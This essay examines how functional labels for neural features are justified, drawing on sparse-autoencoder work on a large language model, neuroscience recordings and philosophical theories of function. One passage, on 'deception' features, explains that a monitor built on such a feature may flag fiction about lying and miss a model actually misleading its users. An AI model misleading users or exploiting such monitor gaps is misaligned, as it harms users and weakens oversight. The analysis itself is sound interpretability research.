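# Justifying functional labels for neural features from shared activation patterns

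## Units, activations and the labels given to them

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many small components, and researchers often name a component after the situations in which it is active. Neuroscientists call some cells in a monkey's brain "mirror" neurons because they fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Brain-imaging researchers speak of "pain" regions, and researchers who study language models report "deception" features. These names are shorthand for observations of when a component is active, but readers easily take them as claims about what the component does.

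Researchers usually justify a functional label by observing that a component is active in conditions A, B and C, which seem to have something in common, and concluding that the component represents what they share or has the function of handling it. This conclusion can be wrong even if the observations are correct.

*Human brain local field potential recordings* is a collection of recordings made with electrodes inside people's brains. It includes a cell in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, that fired two or three times a second on average and more often during verbal tasks. The researchers took this as "suggesting its involvement in the cognitive processes engaged in these tasks". Their caution is warranted because a verbal task makes a person read words, remember them and concentrate, and the higher firing rate doesn't show which of these the cell contributes to, or whether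 it contributes to any.

### Neurons, directions and features

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when those signals are strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A cell's spikes all look much alike, so researchers mostly measure its firing rate, the number of spikes in a given time. They place a very fine electrode close to the cell. The electrode also picks up neighbouring cells, so software has to sort the spikes into separate neurons by their shape, size and timing. In *Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping*, researchers sampled the voltage about 24,000 times a second, sorted the spikes, smoothed each cell's spikes into a continuous rate and averaged the trials from matching conditions. "This neuron is active in condition A" is therefore normally a statement about an average, for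 a cell identified by sorting software. The sorting can be checked because a neuron cannot fire again for a few milliseconds after a spike. In one hippocampal recording, fewer than 0.56% of the 9,543 spikes came that soon after another, which is good evidence that the spikes came from one cell.

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks just turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Researchers can read its exact value for every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model processes.

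Researchers use "unit" for a single neuron, biological or artificial. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many artificial neurons that researchers treat as one component. For example, if a direction gives two neurons weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and an input gives them activations of 3 and 1, the input's activation along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The name comes from geometry, because the weights define a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a unit or direction that someone proposes as a meaningful component of the network.

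There are endlessly many directions to choose from, and a common tool for choosing is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Write *x* for the list of activations at one token. The SAE first computes an activation for each feature *i*:

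$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

It then rebuilds the original list from the features that came out above zero:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *e* and *d* are lists of learned weights, *d* is the feature's direction, and the *b* terms are learned constants. Training penalises both the distance between *x* and its rebuilt version and the total feature activation. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which left up to 35% that no feature label could cover.

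The two formulas show why features are difficult to name. The weights *e* determine when a feature is active, and the direction *d* is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The training objective does not include how activity along *d* affects the rest of the model.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the mainstay of human brain imaging, tracks neural activity indirectly, through oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal, as *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* explains. Active tissue draws in more fresh blood than it uses, so the signal usually rises where neurons have been active. The scanner records one value for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. A voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains roughly 16,000 to 24,000 neurons, according to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging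 reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*. A voxel can therefore respond in two conditions even if no single neuron in it responds to both. For this reason, *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* rules out using fMRI to infer how selective individual neurons are, that is, how far each responds to one kind of condition and not to others.

The fMRI signal is also an imperfect proxy for neural activity, so an "active" region in a brain scan is a different finding from an "active" neuron. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reports that the signal follows an area's input and internal processing more closely than its output spikes. In some experiments, the blood response was undiminished even though spiking had stopped entirely. Attention and arousal can also change the signal, and fMRI may not distinguish inhibition from excitation.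 *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025) describes "discordant" voxels, in which the fMRI signal and the tissue's use of oxygen change in opposite directions.

### Response labels and functional labels

A response label names the inputs that make a feature active. A functional label names what the feature contributes to the processing or behaviour of the whole system. The same feature can have both.

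Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired at a misspelled variable name, "rihgt" for "right", in a short Python program. It also fired at the same misspelling in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire at "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a feature for typos in general. It did fire at a division by zero and at a function call with invalid input. "Errors in code" is therefore a good and fairly well-tested response label for this feature.

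None of this shows whether the feature controls anything, as they point out. They forced its activation up to three times its normal maximum while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent fault. When they forced the activation far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that a correct program would have given. "Makes the model predict an error message" is a functional label, and it does not follow from the response label. A feature with exactly the same responses could have helped the model to repair the mistake or to guess that the programmer was a beginner, or it could have had little or no effect. Even the functional label is open to argument. With the feature forced down and one extra marker at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the program without the bug, though this result was sensitive to the details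 of the prompt.

A similar gap exists with probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) borrow the point from neuroscience that even if a strong enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, it would not follow that the retina recognises objects.

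Many labels in circulation are response labels because people make them mainly from the inputs that activate a feature. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which uses SAE features to interpret how AI agents use software tools, follows a typical procedure. The researchers collect a feature's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it responds most strongly, and have a language model turn a summary of them into a short label. They then check the label against the strongest examples, which again show only what the feature responds to. The instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also give the labelling model the words that a feature pushes the output toward or away from, and they allow labels of the form "say X" as well as "represents X". A "say X" label is functional, but it covers only the feature's effect on the next piece of text. Under these instructions, the labelling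 model must still treat the inputs as its primary evidence.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which are tied to much the same information in every context, from "pointer-like" features, where what stays the same across contexts is the function they support. A list of inputs seems a poor guide to naming pointer-like features.

The distinction matters because people act on labels. A developer might monitor a "deception" feature to catch a model misleading its users, or cite the feature to explain why the model gave a certain answer. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception but warned against reading too much into them, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. If the feature only responds to the topic of lying, a monitor built on it will flag a spy novel and may miss a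 model misleading its users.

Loose wording of this kind is common in published work. In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. They attributed this more to a young field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

### One feature, three labels

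Suppose a feature responds when a person is injured, when they see someone else's injury, and when they are excluded from a group. A researcher might call it a "suffering" feature, but "negative event" and "attention-grabbing event" fit just as well. Two more conditions would help distinguish these labels. News of a stock market fall, in a report that shows nobody suffering, would test whether the feature responds to negative events without suffering. A lottery win would test whether it responds to attention-grabbing events that aren't negative.

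| Condition | If the label is "suffering" | If it is "negative event" | If it is "attention-grabbing event" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own injury | active | active | active |
| Seeing another's injury | active | active | active |
| Being excluded | active | active | active |
| Stock-market fall, nobody shown suffering | inactive | active | active |
| Lottery win | inactive | inactive | active |

The first three rows are identical across the columns, so evidence from those conditions can't favour one label over another. A hundred more examples of burns, funerals and playground quarrels would make "suffering" look better supported without ruling out the other two labels. The last two rows, the market fall and the lottery win, can distinguish the labels. If the feature is active in both, only "attention-grabbing event" fits. If it is active for the market fall but not the lottery win, only "negative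 event" fits. If it is active for neither, "suffering" is the only one of the three that fits, though labels not yet considered, such as "harm to someone nearby", might also fit. If it is active for the lottery win but not the market fall, all three labels are wrong.

The new conditions rest on further assumptions. The market report has to be gripping, or a feature for attention-grabbing events would be inactive on it and the result would wrongly support the label "suffering". The report also must not make the reader think of ruined savers, which is harder to guarantee. Real activations also vary in degree. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A table of "active" and "inactive" would omit that difference, and its entries would depend on the threshold the researcher picked.

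Even if the feature passed on all five rows, that would justify "suffering" only as a response label. The feature might help to recognise suffering or to prompt an offer of help, or it might do neither.

### Why one component responds to several things

When different inputs activate the same feature, researchers usually explain this by a concept the inputs share. Sometimes this explanation is quite convincing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to encyclopedia sentences about it in several languages, and it is hard to think of anything these inputs share except their subject.

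Often, though, a simpler property would also explain the activations. The first three programs that activated the code-error feature all contained the string "rihgt", and only the English sentence ruled out that string as the cause. In the invented case, the cause might be the word "hurt", which English speakers use for both injuries and exclusion. It helps to know which part of each input caused the activation, but that may not be the part where activation peaks. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an image feature labelled "Despair" whose activation peaks on a patch of background floor. When the researchers traced the activation back through the network, they found that it depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

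The conditions may also place the same general demand on the system. Injury, the sight of injury and exclusion all hold a person's attention and raise arousal, so a component that responds to arousal will respond to all three even if it has nothing to do with suffering as such. This problem is inherent in fMRI because, as Logothetis points out, the signal cannot easily separate a region's specific work from these general changes in attention and arousal.

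Another possibility is that two things nearly always occurred together during training, so the network had little pressure to develop separate components for them. The same kind of correlation can also prevent a researcher from separating them. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes will not recover either one separately. The available data may then give no reason to prefer one label over the other, and only new inputs that break the correlation can help.

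Finally, one component may have several unrelated uses. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A common example is a unit in an image network that responds to both cats and cars. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, so that unrelated features share neurons. Templeton and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) allows for this in its labelling method for image networks, which sorts a neuron's strongest responses into clusters and proposes a separate concept for each. A researcher who expects a single label will look for something that all the examples share, and will generally find something even when the neuron's uses are unrelated.

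### Changing a component instead of watching it

Researchers learn what a feature does by intervening on it and seeing how the model's output changes. In ablation, they remove the feature's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. In steering, they add a direction to the model's activations or raise a feature's activation. In activation patching, they replace an activation from one run with the one recorded on another input.

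Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, write steering as

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,\hat{w}$$

where *h* is the model's activations at a token, *ŵ* the feature's direction scaled to length one and *c* the strength of the push, which can be negative. If the invented feature sat in a language model, a researcher could ablate it and see whether the model still recognised distress in a story, steer with it on a recipe and see what crept in, or patch its activation from a story about an injury into a matching story without one. Neuroscientists can also disturb or stimulate brain tissue, but, as Ivanova and colleagues observe, usually with much less precision.

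These experiments support limited claims about effects. Joshi and colleagues take the example of a model's refusals of harmful requests. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism. The strength of the intervention also matters. Templeton and colleagues got Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation. The result fits the label, but the feature never reaches that level in ordinary use, so the effect may differ from the feature's normal function.

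## Philosophical accounts of what a component is for

Philosophers of biology have long debated what makes something a component's normal function, mostly using hearts and kidneys as examples. They have two main answers. On the causal-role account, a component's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. On the selected-effect account, its function is whatever components of its kind did in the past that explains why it is there now.

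### Function as causal role

Cummins (1975) set out the causal-role account in *Functional Analysis*, arguing against the common assumption that naming a part's function explains why the part exists. One of his counterexamples is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that removes excess water from single-celled freshwater organisms. Related marine organisms also have the sac, although their problem is too little water. The sac is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so that reason can't be removing excess water. Its function instead explains how the freshwater organism avoids bursting.

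Cummins defines function in terms of such explanations. Take a component *x*, a system *s* and an analysis *A* that explains how *s* is able to do something, ψ. Relative to *A*, the function of *x* is to do φ if

- *x* is capable of doing φ in *s*, and
- *A* adequately explains how *s* can do ψ, partly by appealing to the fact that *x* can do φ.

His simplest example is an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but their function on the line is whichever of these explains how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, a skill may matter for one and be irrelevant to the other. Functions are therefore relative to a capacity of the whole system, and a label like "error detector" is incomplete because it omits that capacity.

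Cummins himself raises an awkward consequence of the account. The circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, and the heart's beating explains the throb, so the heart would seem to have the function of making noise. He replies that an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' abilities are than the ability they explain, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. Explaining a noise by a noisy part does badly on all three criteria. But this makes function a matter of degree, as he admits. A researcher determined to find a function for a feature can probably find something the network does that the feature affects, and the definition alone won't rule out calling that the feature's function.

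A causal-role label needs evidence about how the system works now. The researcher has to name the capacity and show both that the component can do what the label claims and that the system performs the task this way. Steering a feature far above its normal range is evidence only of what the component can do, and Cummins points out that something may be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump.

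### Function as selected effect

The selected-effect account goes back to Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973). Godfrey-Smith (1993) says in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* that the article reoriented the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Wright's formula as follows: the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a metal pole and an electric current runs through him, which stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, yet nobody would call that its function. Wright conceded the point, and most later versions of the account require a process of selection.

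In Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), an item has the "proper function" of doing something if, roughly, it is a copy of earlier items that did that thing, and it exists because they did it. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends a narrower version for biology, in which a trait's function is the effect that natural selection favoured it for. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is the heart's function.

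The main advantage of this account is that it allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. On Cummins's definition neither has that function, because neither can do the task. The drawback is that a thing's function depends on its history even when that history makes no difference to its present behaviour. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that forms by accident. Its heart pumps but has no proper function, because it wasn't copied from anything. She accepts this conclusion and compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold.

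Some versions of the account let forms of selection other than natural selection, such as learning, confer functions. Justin Garson proposes counting any process that retains some structures in preference to others. Training a neural network looks like such a process because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and structure that helps tends to survive. On this reading, a feature's function would be whatever it did during training that explains why the network has it.

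The evidence would then have to come from the model's history. A researcher might compare saved copies of the model from different stages of training and check which errors rose or fell as the feature developed. Sparse autoencoders complicate this because their directions come from a separate training run. A direction could appear in the autoencoder because it helps reconstruct activations, even if the language model did not develop it for anything.

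### When the two accounts give different labels

Suppose a language model acquired a direction because it helped to predict the wording of spam emails. A company then deploys the model as an office assistant, where the direction's main effect is to make the assistant refuse to open links. Relative to the assistant's ability to handle email safely, the direction's causal-role label is "makes the assistant refuse links". Its selected-effect label is "helps to predict spam". Both labels can be true, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. If the company trained the model further and the direction persisted because of the refusals, the selected-effect label might change too. Some versions of the selected-effect account count only recent selection, so they imply that a penguin's flippers aren't for flying, even though they evolved from wings that were.

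Clouds are a natural example of the same divergence. They function as rain producers in the water cycle, so they have a causal role, but Millikan denies that they are *for* making rain. She calls Cummins's notion "highly illuminating" and takes it to describe what something functions as rather than what its purpose is.

Others see more of a conflict. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, argues that Cummins misrepresented how evolutionary explanations use functions, and that history can help constrain an analysis of how a system works. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, holds that explanations of how bodies and brains work use a notion of normal function that is not the one Cummins originally defined. If she is right, neuroscientists who describe what a brain cell does usually mean what it does when working properly, which a recording from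 one cell can't establish on its own.

The causal-role reading is the easier one to test in artificial networks, because researchers can intervene on a finished model without knowing how it developed. It is also closer to what people need to know when they monitor or edit a model. But it offers no obvious sense in which a feature could malfunction, and people do talk as if features can. For example, they call it a false alarm when a "deception" feature is active on an honest answer, which implies a standard that the feature has failed to meet.

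### Flies, pellets and the disjunction problem

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Some fibres responded best when a small dark object moved into the part of the visual field they covered, and did not respond when only the background moved. The researchers thought this was an excellent description of a system for detecting bugs. In the 1970s Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues found cells further along the visual pathway, in the toad's midbrain, that responded strongly to a dark strip moving lengthwise, as a worm does, and weakly to the same strip moving sideways. The toads likewise hunted the lengthwise strip and mostly ignored the sideways one.

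A cell that responds to both worms and cardboard strips could be a worm detector that responds to cardboard by mistake, or a detector of long things moving lengthwise that is working correctly. For the frog, philosophers usually consider three labels: "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing". The labels differ in which responses count as mistakes.

| In front of the frog | Cell | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
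|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fly | active | correct | correct | correct |
| Small edible beetle, moving | active | false alarm | correct | correct |
| Moving pellet | active | false alarm | false alarm | correct |
| Motionless dead fly | inactive | miss | miss | correct |

The cell's activity is the same under every label, so recordings alone can't show which label is right. Choosing the label that makes every response correct would mean that no response could be an error. The simplest causal theory of meaning, which holds that an internal state represents whatever causes it, has the same problem. If someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat, the paper causes the state that represents cats. On this theory, the state therefore means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or"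 in the unwanted meaning. It also arises without any error, as when talk of a friend's childhood dog reminds someone of their cat.

People who label features in artificial neural networks face the problem whenever the examples don't all fit a simple label. If a feature is active on nineteen passages about fraud and one about gardening, a researcher may call it a "fraud" feature with one false alarm, or a "fraud or gardening" feature with none. The activations are compatible with both labels. A researcher who chooses "fraud" assumes that the activation on the gardening passage is a mistake, and needs a reason for that assumption besides the label's simplicity.

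Selected effects look like a natural source of support, since they give a sense to the idea that a component is supposed to do something. Fodor denied that this helps. If flies and small dark moving things nearly always coincided where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other, and natural selection could not have favoured "fly" over "small dark moving thing". His verdict, which Shapiro quotes in *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992), was that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". (Teleology here means explanation by purpose or function.)

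The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, and two properties that occur together may not both be causes. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, for example, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This reply is correct, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. The cell helped frogs survive by responding to small dark moving things, and this led to a meal. The object's look and its nutritional value were both causes, so the account still has to specify which one fixes the meaning of the cell's response.

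### Three answers, three frogs

Fred Dretske argues that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. R indicates C only if, given normal background conditions, C is certain whenever R occurs. A component can acquire the function of indicating something and later fail to indicate it, so misrepresentation is possible. But if floating debris also set off a frog's fly-responsive cell while its function was developing, the cell never indicated flies, unless the background conditions somehow exclude debris.

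Dretske worried more about certain marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both readings are possible because the bacteria find the sediment only by following the field. Dretske suggested that a state has a definite meaning only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of cues could be the meaning instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete.

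A feature that responds to bridges through several routes, such as pictures and descriptions, is a better candidate for meaning "bridge" than one with a single trigger. But once training ends and the weights stop changing, the network is in much the same position as Loewer's dead creature. The list of inputs that activate the feature may be enormous, but it is fixed, so "any of these inputs" remains a possible label.

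Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. The frog's prey-catching system uses the cell's activity to aim the tongue. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on this view the cell's activity means "frog food", and its response to a pellet is a false alarm. The cell could often have been wrong and still have this meaning, provided it was right often enough for the system to be worth having.

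Critics reply that the conditions for success include far more than anyone would want in a label. The frog also needed the fly to be free of disease, and no crow to be standing nearby. Paul Pietroski makes a related objection with an invented example. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads solely because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the inner state means something like "no snorf here", even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and will walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this conclusion, arguing that unless we separate what causes a representation from what it represents, no animal could represent food as nourishing,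 since nourishment is invisible.

Neander bases content on what the producing system can respond to. Selection could have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to a certain look, but not for responding to nutritional value, because nothing in the system is sensitive to nutritional value. The cell therefore means "small dark moving thing". By the same reasoning, the content in the kimu's case is "red". Neander adds that scientific explanations of vision need this kind of content, because the visual system has to process visible properties before an animal can respond to invisible ones.

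One objection to Neander's account is that the frog is hardly ever wrong, since a pellet is small, dark and moving, and snapping at it therefore isn't a mistake. Neander can reply that errors still occur. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. A more serious limitation is that the theory covers only sensory states. It can't be extended directly to abstract concepts, because nothing about tomorrow, for example, has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Many of the features that interest AI researchers have abstract labels.

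None of the three has won general acceptance. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts can't solve the problem and offers another version of the selection-based approach. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University hold that nobody properly solved it, while the blogger thinks the theories made important progress.

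Researchers often don't need to choose between Neander's and Millikan's accounts. They can report that a cell responds to any small dark moving object and that its activity leads to snapping, and leave open whether it "means" food. The choice matters when someone will use the label to count errors. Suppose a "deception" feature is active on a sincere apology for lying. The feature is working correctly if its label follows Neander's approach, such as "talk of lies". If the label follows Millikan's, whether this activation is an error depends on which condition made the feature useful to the rest of the network during training, and usually nobody knows that.

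### Use by later stages

Millikan's theory gives a central role to the users of a representation, and other philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless something uses it. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should explain what it does that makes it one, a demand he calls the job description challenge. Reliable activity isn't enough. A gun's firing pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and it sets off the round, but saying that it represents the trigger explains nothing more. Similarly, a cell in a frog that responds to small dark objects and triggers a snap may be only a reliable link between the two, not a representation.

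Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) proposes an explanatory role for representations. Some systems reliably achieve certain outcomes because evolution or learning has shaped them to do so. If an internal state correlates with some condition in the world, and the system achieves the outcome by exploiting that correlation, the correlation helps explain the system's success. A correlation that no later process exploits does not explain the system's behaviour, however striking it looks to the person recording it.

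Ewert's work on toads comes closer to meeting this requirement than Lettvin's work on frogs. Electrically stimulating a toad's midbrain made the toad turn and snap as if at prey, which links that region to the behaviour as well as the stimulus. But this does not show that the worm-selective cells in particular are responsible, because an electrode affects many cells at once.

By this standard, a successful probe of an artificial network isn't enough, since later layers may not use the information it detects. Similarly, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words.

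### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues turn distinctions like these into a scale for research on superposition. Each level is a different claim about a feature and needs its own evidence.

| Level | Name | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value from the activations better than a baseline that ignores them |
| 2 | Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the value to within a stated error |
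| 3 | Identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction from samples of activations, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale |
| 4 | Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activations |
| 5 | Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6 | Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts what happens, inside the model and in its behaviour, under changes that played no part in building it |

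It is tempting to read the table as a ladder, with each level guaranteeing those below it and bringing the next within reach. Shi and colleagues reject this reading, and a small example of theirs shows why even levels 1 and 2 come apart. Two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, are each 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of each other. A network with a single dimension stores them as

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

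To score a decoder, they compare its average squared error with the feature's variance:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best linear decoder scores exactly 0.5 for each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that reads a positive *h* as *f*₁ and a negative *h* as *f*₂ does much better. It fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*², so its score is

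$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.99. Both features satisfy level 1, but whether they satisfy level 2 depends on the type of decoder. A researcher who used only a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the network hardly represents them.

Level 2 doesn't guarantee level 3 either. If two features have independent values drawn from the same bell curve and are stored at right angles in two dimensions, someone who knew the directions could read both values perfectly. But the activations form a round cloud, so a method that uses only the activations can't distinguish the true pair of directions from the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each rotated feature would be a mixture of the real ones, and its label would describe that mixture.

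Even if a method finds the true direction, the network may not use it, so level 3 doesn't imply level 5. Level 5 doesn't imply level 2 either, because a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value accurately enough to pass that level. A poor decoding score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

Level 4 concerns the set of features as a whole, and a replacement can preserve behaviour while working differently from the original. An artificial pump can keep blood circulating, but its design doesn't show how heart muscle contracts. Similarly, a reconstruction that leaves a model's answers unchanged may not break the computation into the steps the model takes, which is what level 6 requires.

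Passing level 5 also doesn't guarantee passing level 6. For Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error feature, the label "makes the model predict an error message" is based on a real causal effect, but nobody could have predicted from that label that forcing the feature down might also lead the model to fix the bug.

Response labels need evidence at the lower levels, and causal-role labels need at least level 5. A full analysis in Cummins's sense, which explains how the system manages a task, comes closest to level 6. The scale does not cover selected effects, because all six levels concern the network as it is now. A network whose weights were set by chance could meet all six, even though its features would have no function on Millikan's account.

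## Recordings from single brain cells

Neuroscientists have usually named a brain cell after whatever makes it fire most. Horace Barlow gave this practice a theoretical basis in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He proposed that an animal's perception depends on which few of its high-level sensory cells are active, and that each cell stands for a particular pattern in the outside world, its "trigger feature". On this view, finding a cell's trigger feature also shows what the cell contributes to perception, so the response label is also a functional label. Such cells became known as feature detectors, a term whose history Kevan Martin traced in 1994. The frog's "bug detectors" are among the best-known examples.

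Researchers can label a cell only by the stimuli they test, which is the weakness of this practice. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were projecting dots in front of a cat and getting almost no response from a cell in its visual cortex. Then they noticed that the cell fired when they pushed a new glass slide into the projector. The edge of the slide cast a faint moving line, and the cell responded to lines at that angle. Without this accident, they might have concluded that the cell was unresponsive or called it a weak dot detector.

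### Mirror neurons in the macaque

Mirror neurons were also discovered by accident. In 1991 Vittorio Gallese, a neuroscientist in Parma, was studying cells in F5, an area towards the front of the macaque brain that helps control hand and mouth movements. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons*, he picked up some objects to show a monkey before an experiment. Cells that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again, although the monkey was only watching.

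*Understanding motor events* (di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues, 1992) reported that many F5 cells fired both when a monkey acted and when it watched an experimenter act, for example by taking food from a table or from another person's hand. Often a cell responded only to the sight of the same movement that it fired for when the monkey acted. In *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, Gallese and colleagues (1996) recorded from 532 F5 neurons in two macaques and classed 92 of them, or 17%, as mirror neurons. About 55% of these responded to the sight of only one type of action, most often grasping. Roughly 30% were "strictly congruent", meaning that the seen and performed actions matched in both type and manner, such as a grasp between finger and thumb. Most of the others were "broadly congruent" and might fire when the monkey used that one grip, but also when it saw any kind of grasp.

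Gallese and colleagues also tested several conditions that could have ruled out the label. The cells did not respond to food or objects on their own, to faces, or to a hand miming a grasp with no object present. The monkeys might have been making tiny movements as they watched, so the researchers recorded from hand and mouth muscles and from the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands towards the spinal cord. Neither the muscles nor the primary motor cortex became more active while the monkeys watched.

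These recordings justify a response label, "active when the monkey performs an action and when it sees a similar one", and several independent laboratories have replicated the basic finding. But Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, which Gallese co-wrote, that later large-scale recordings would have found far fewer mirror neurons under the original criteria. Researchers now use the term "mirror neuron" more loosely, applying it to F5 cells that also respond to objects, to actions with tools or to moving inanimate shapes. About 20% of the F5 cells that respond to the sight of hand actions do not fire when the monkey acts in the dark. Gallese and colleagues called these cells "mirror-like", and other researchers largely ignored them for years.

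### How a response became a function

The functional claim appeared in the first paper, where Di Pellegrino and colleagues concluded that premotor neurons can retrieve movements "on the basis of the meaning of the observed actions". Four years later, Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) proposed that the cells' activity represents the observed action and is "at the basis of the understanding of motor events". They also suggested that human speech grew out of an older system for recognising gestures, since watching actions activates part of the human inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with speech. Rizzolatti, Fogassi and Gallese (2001) stated the claim in fully general form in *Neurophysiological mechanisms underlying the understanding and imitation of action*, holding that people understand an action because seeing it activates their own motor representation of it.

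Rizzolatti's laboratory had interpreted similar evidence differently before. Some F5 cells fire when the monkey sees an object it could grasp, and the group took this to mean that seeing the object helps the monkey select a suitable grip. Nobody concluded that these cells underlie an understanding of objects. Mirror neurons could have been interpreted in a similar way from the start, with seeing an action helping the monkey select its own next action. A journal comment that Bownds (2010) reproduced on his blog argues that the group set this interpretation aside because monkeys did not seem to behave as it would predict. Later evidence suggested that they do, which removed the original reason for preferring "action understanding".

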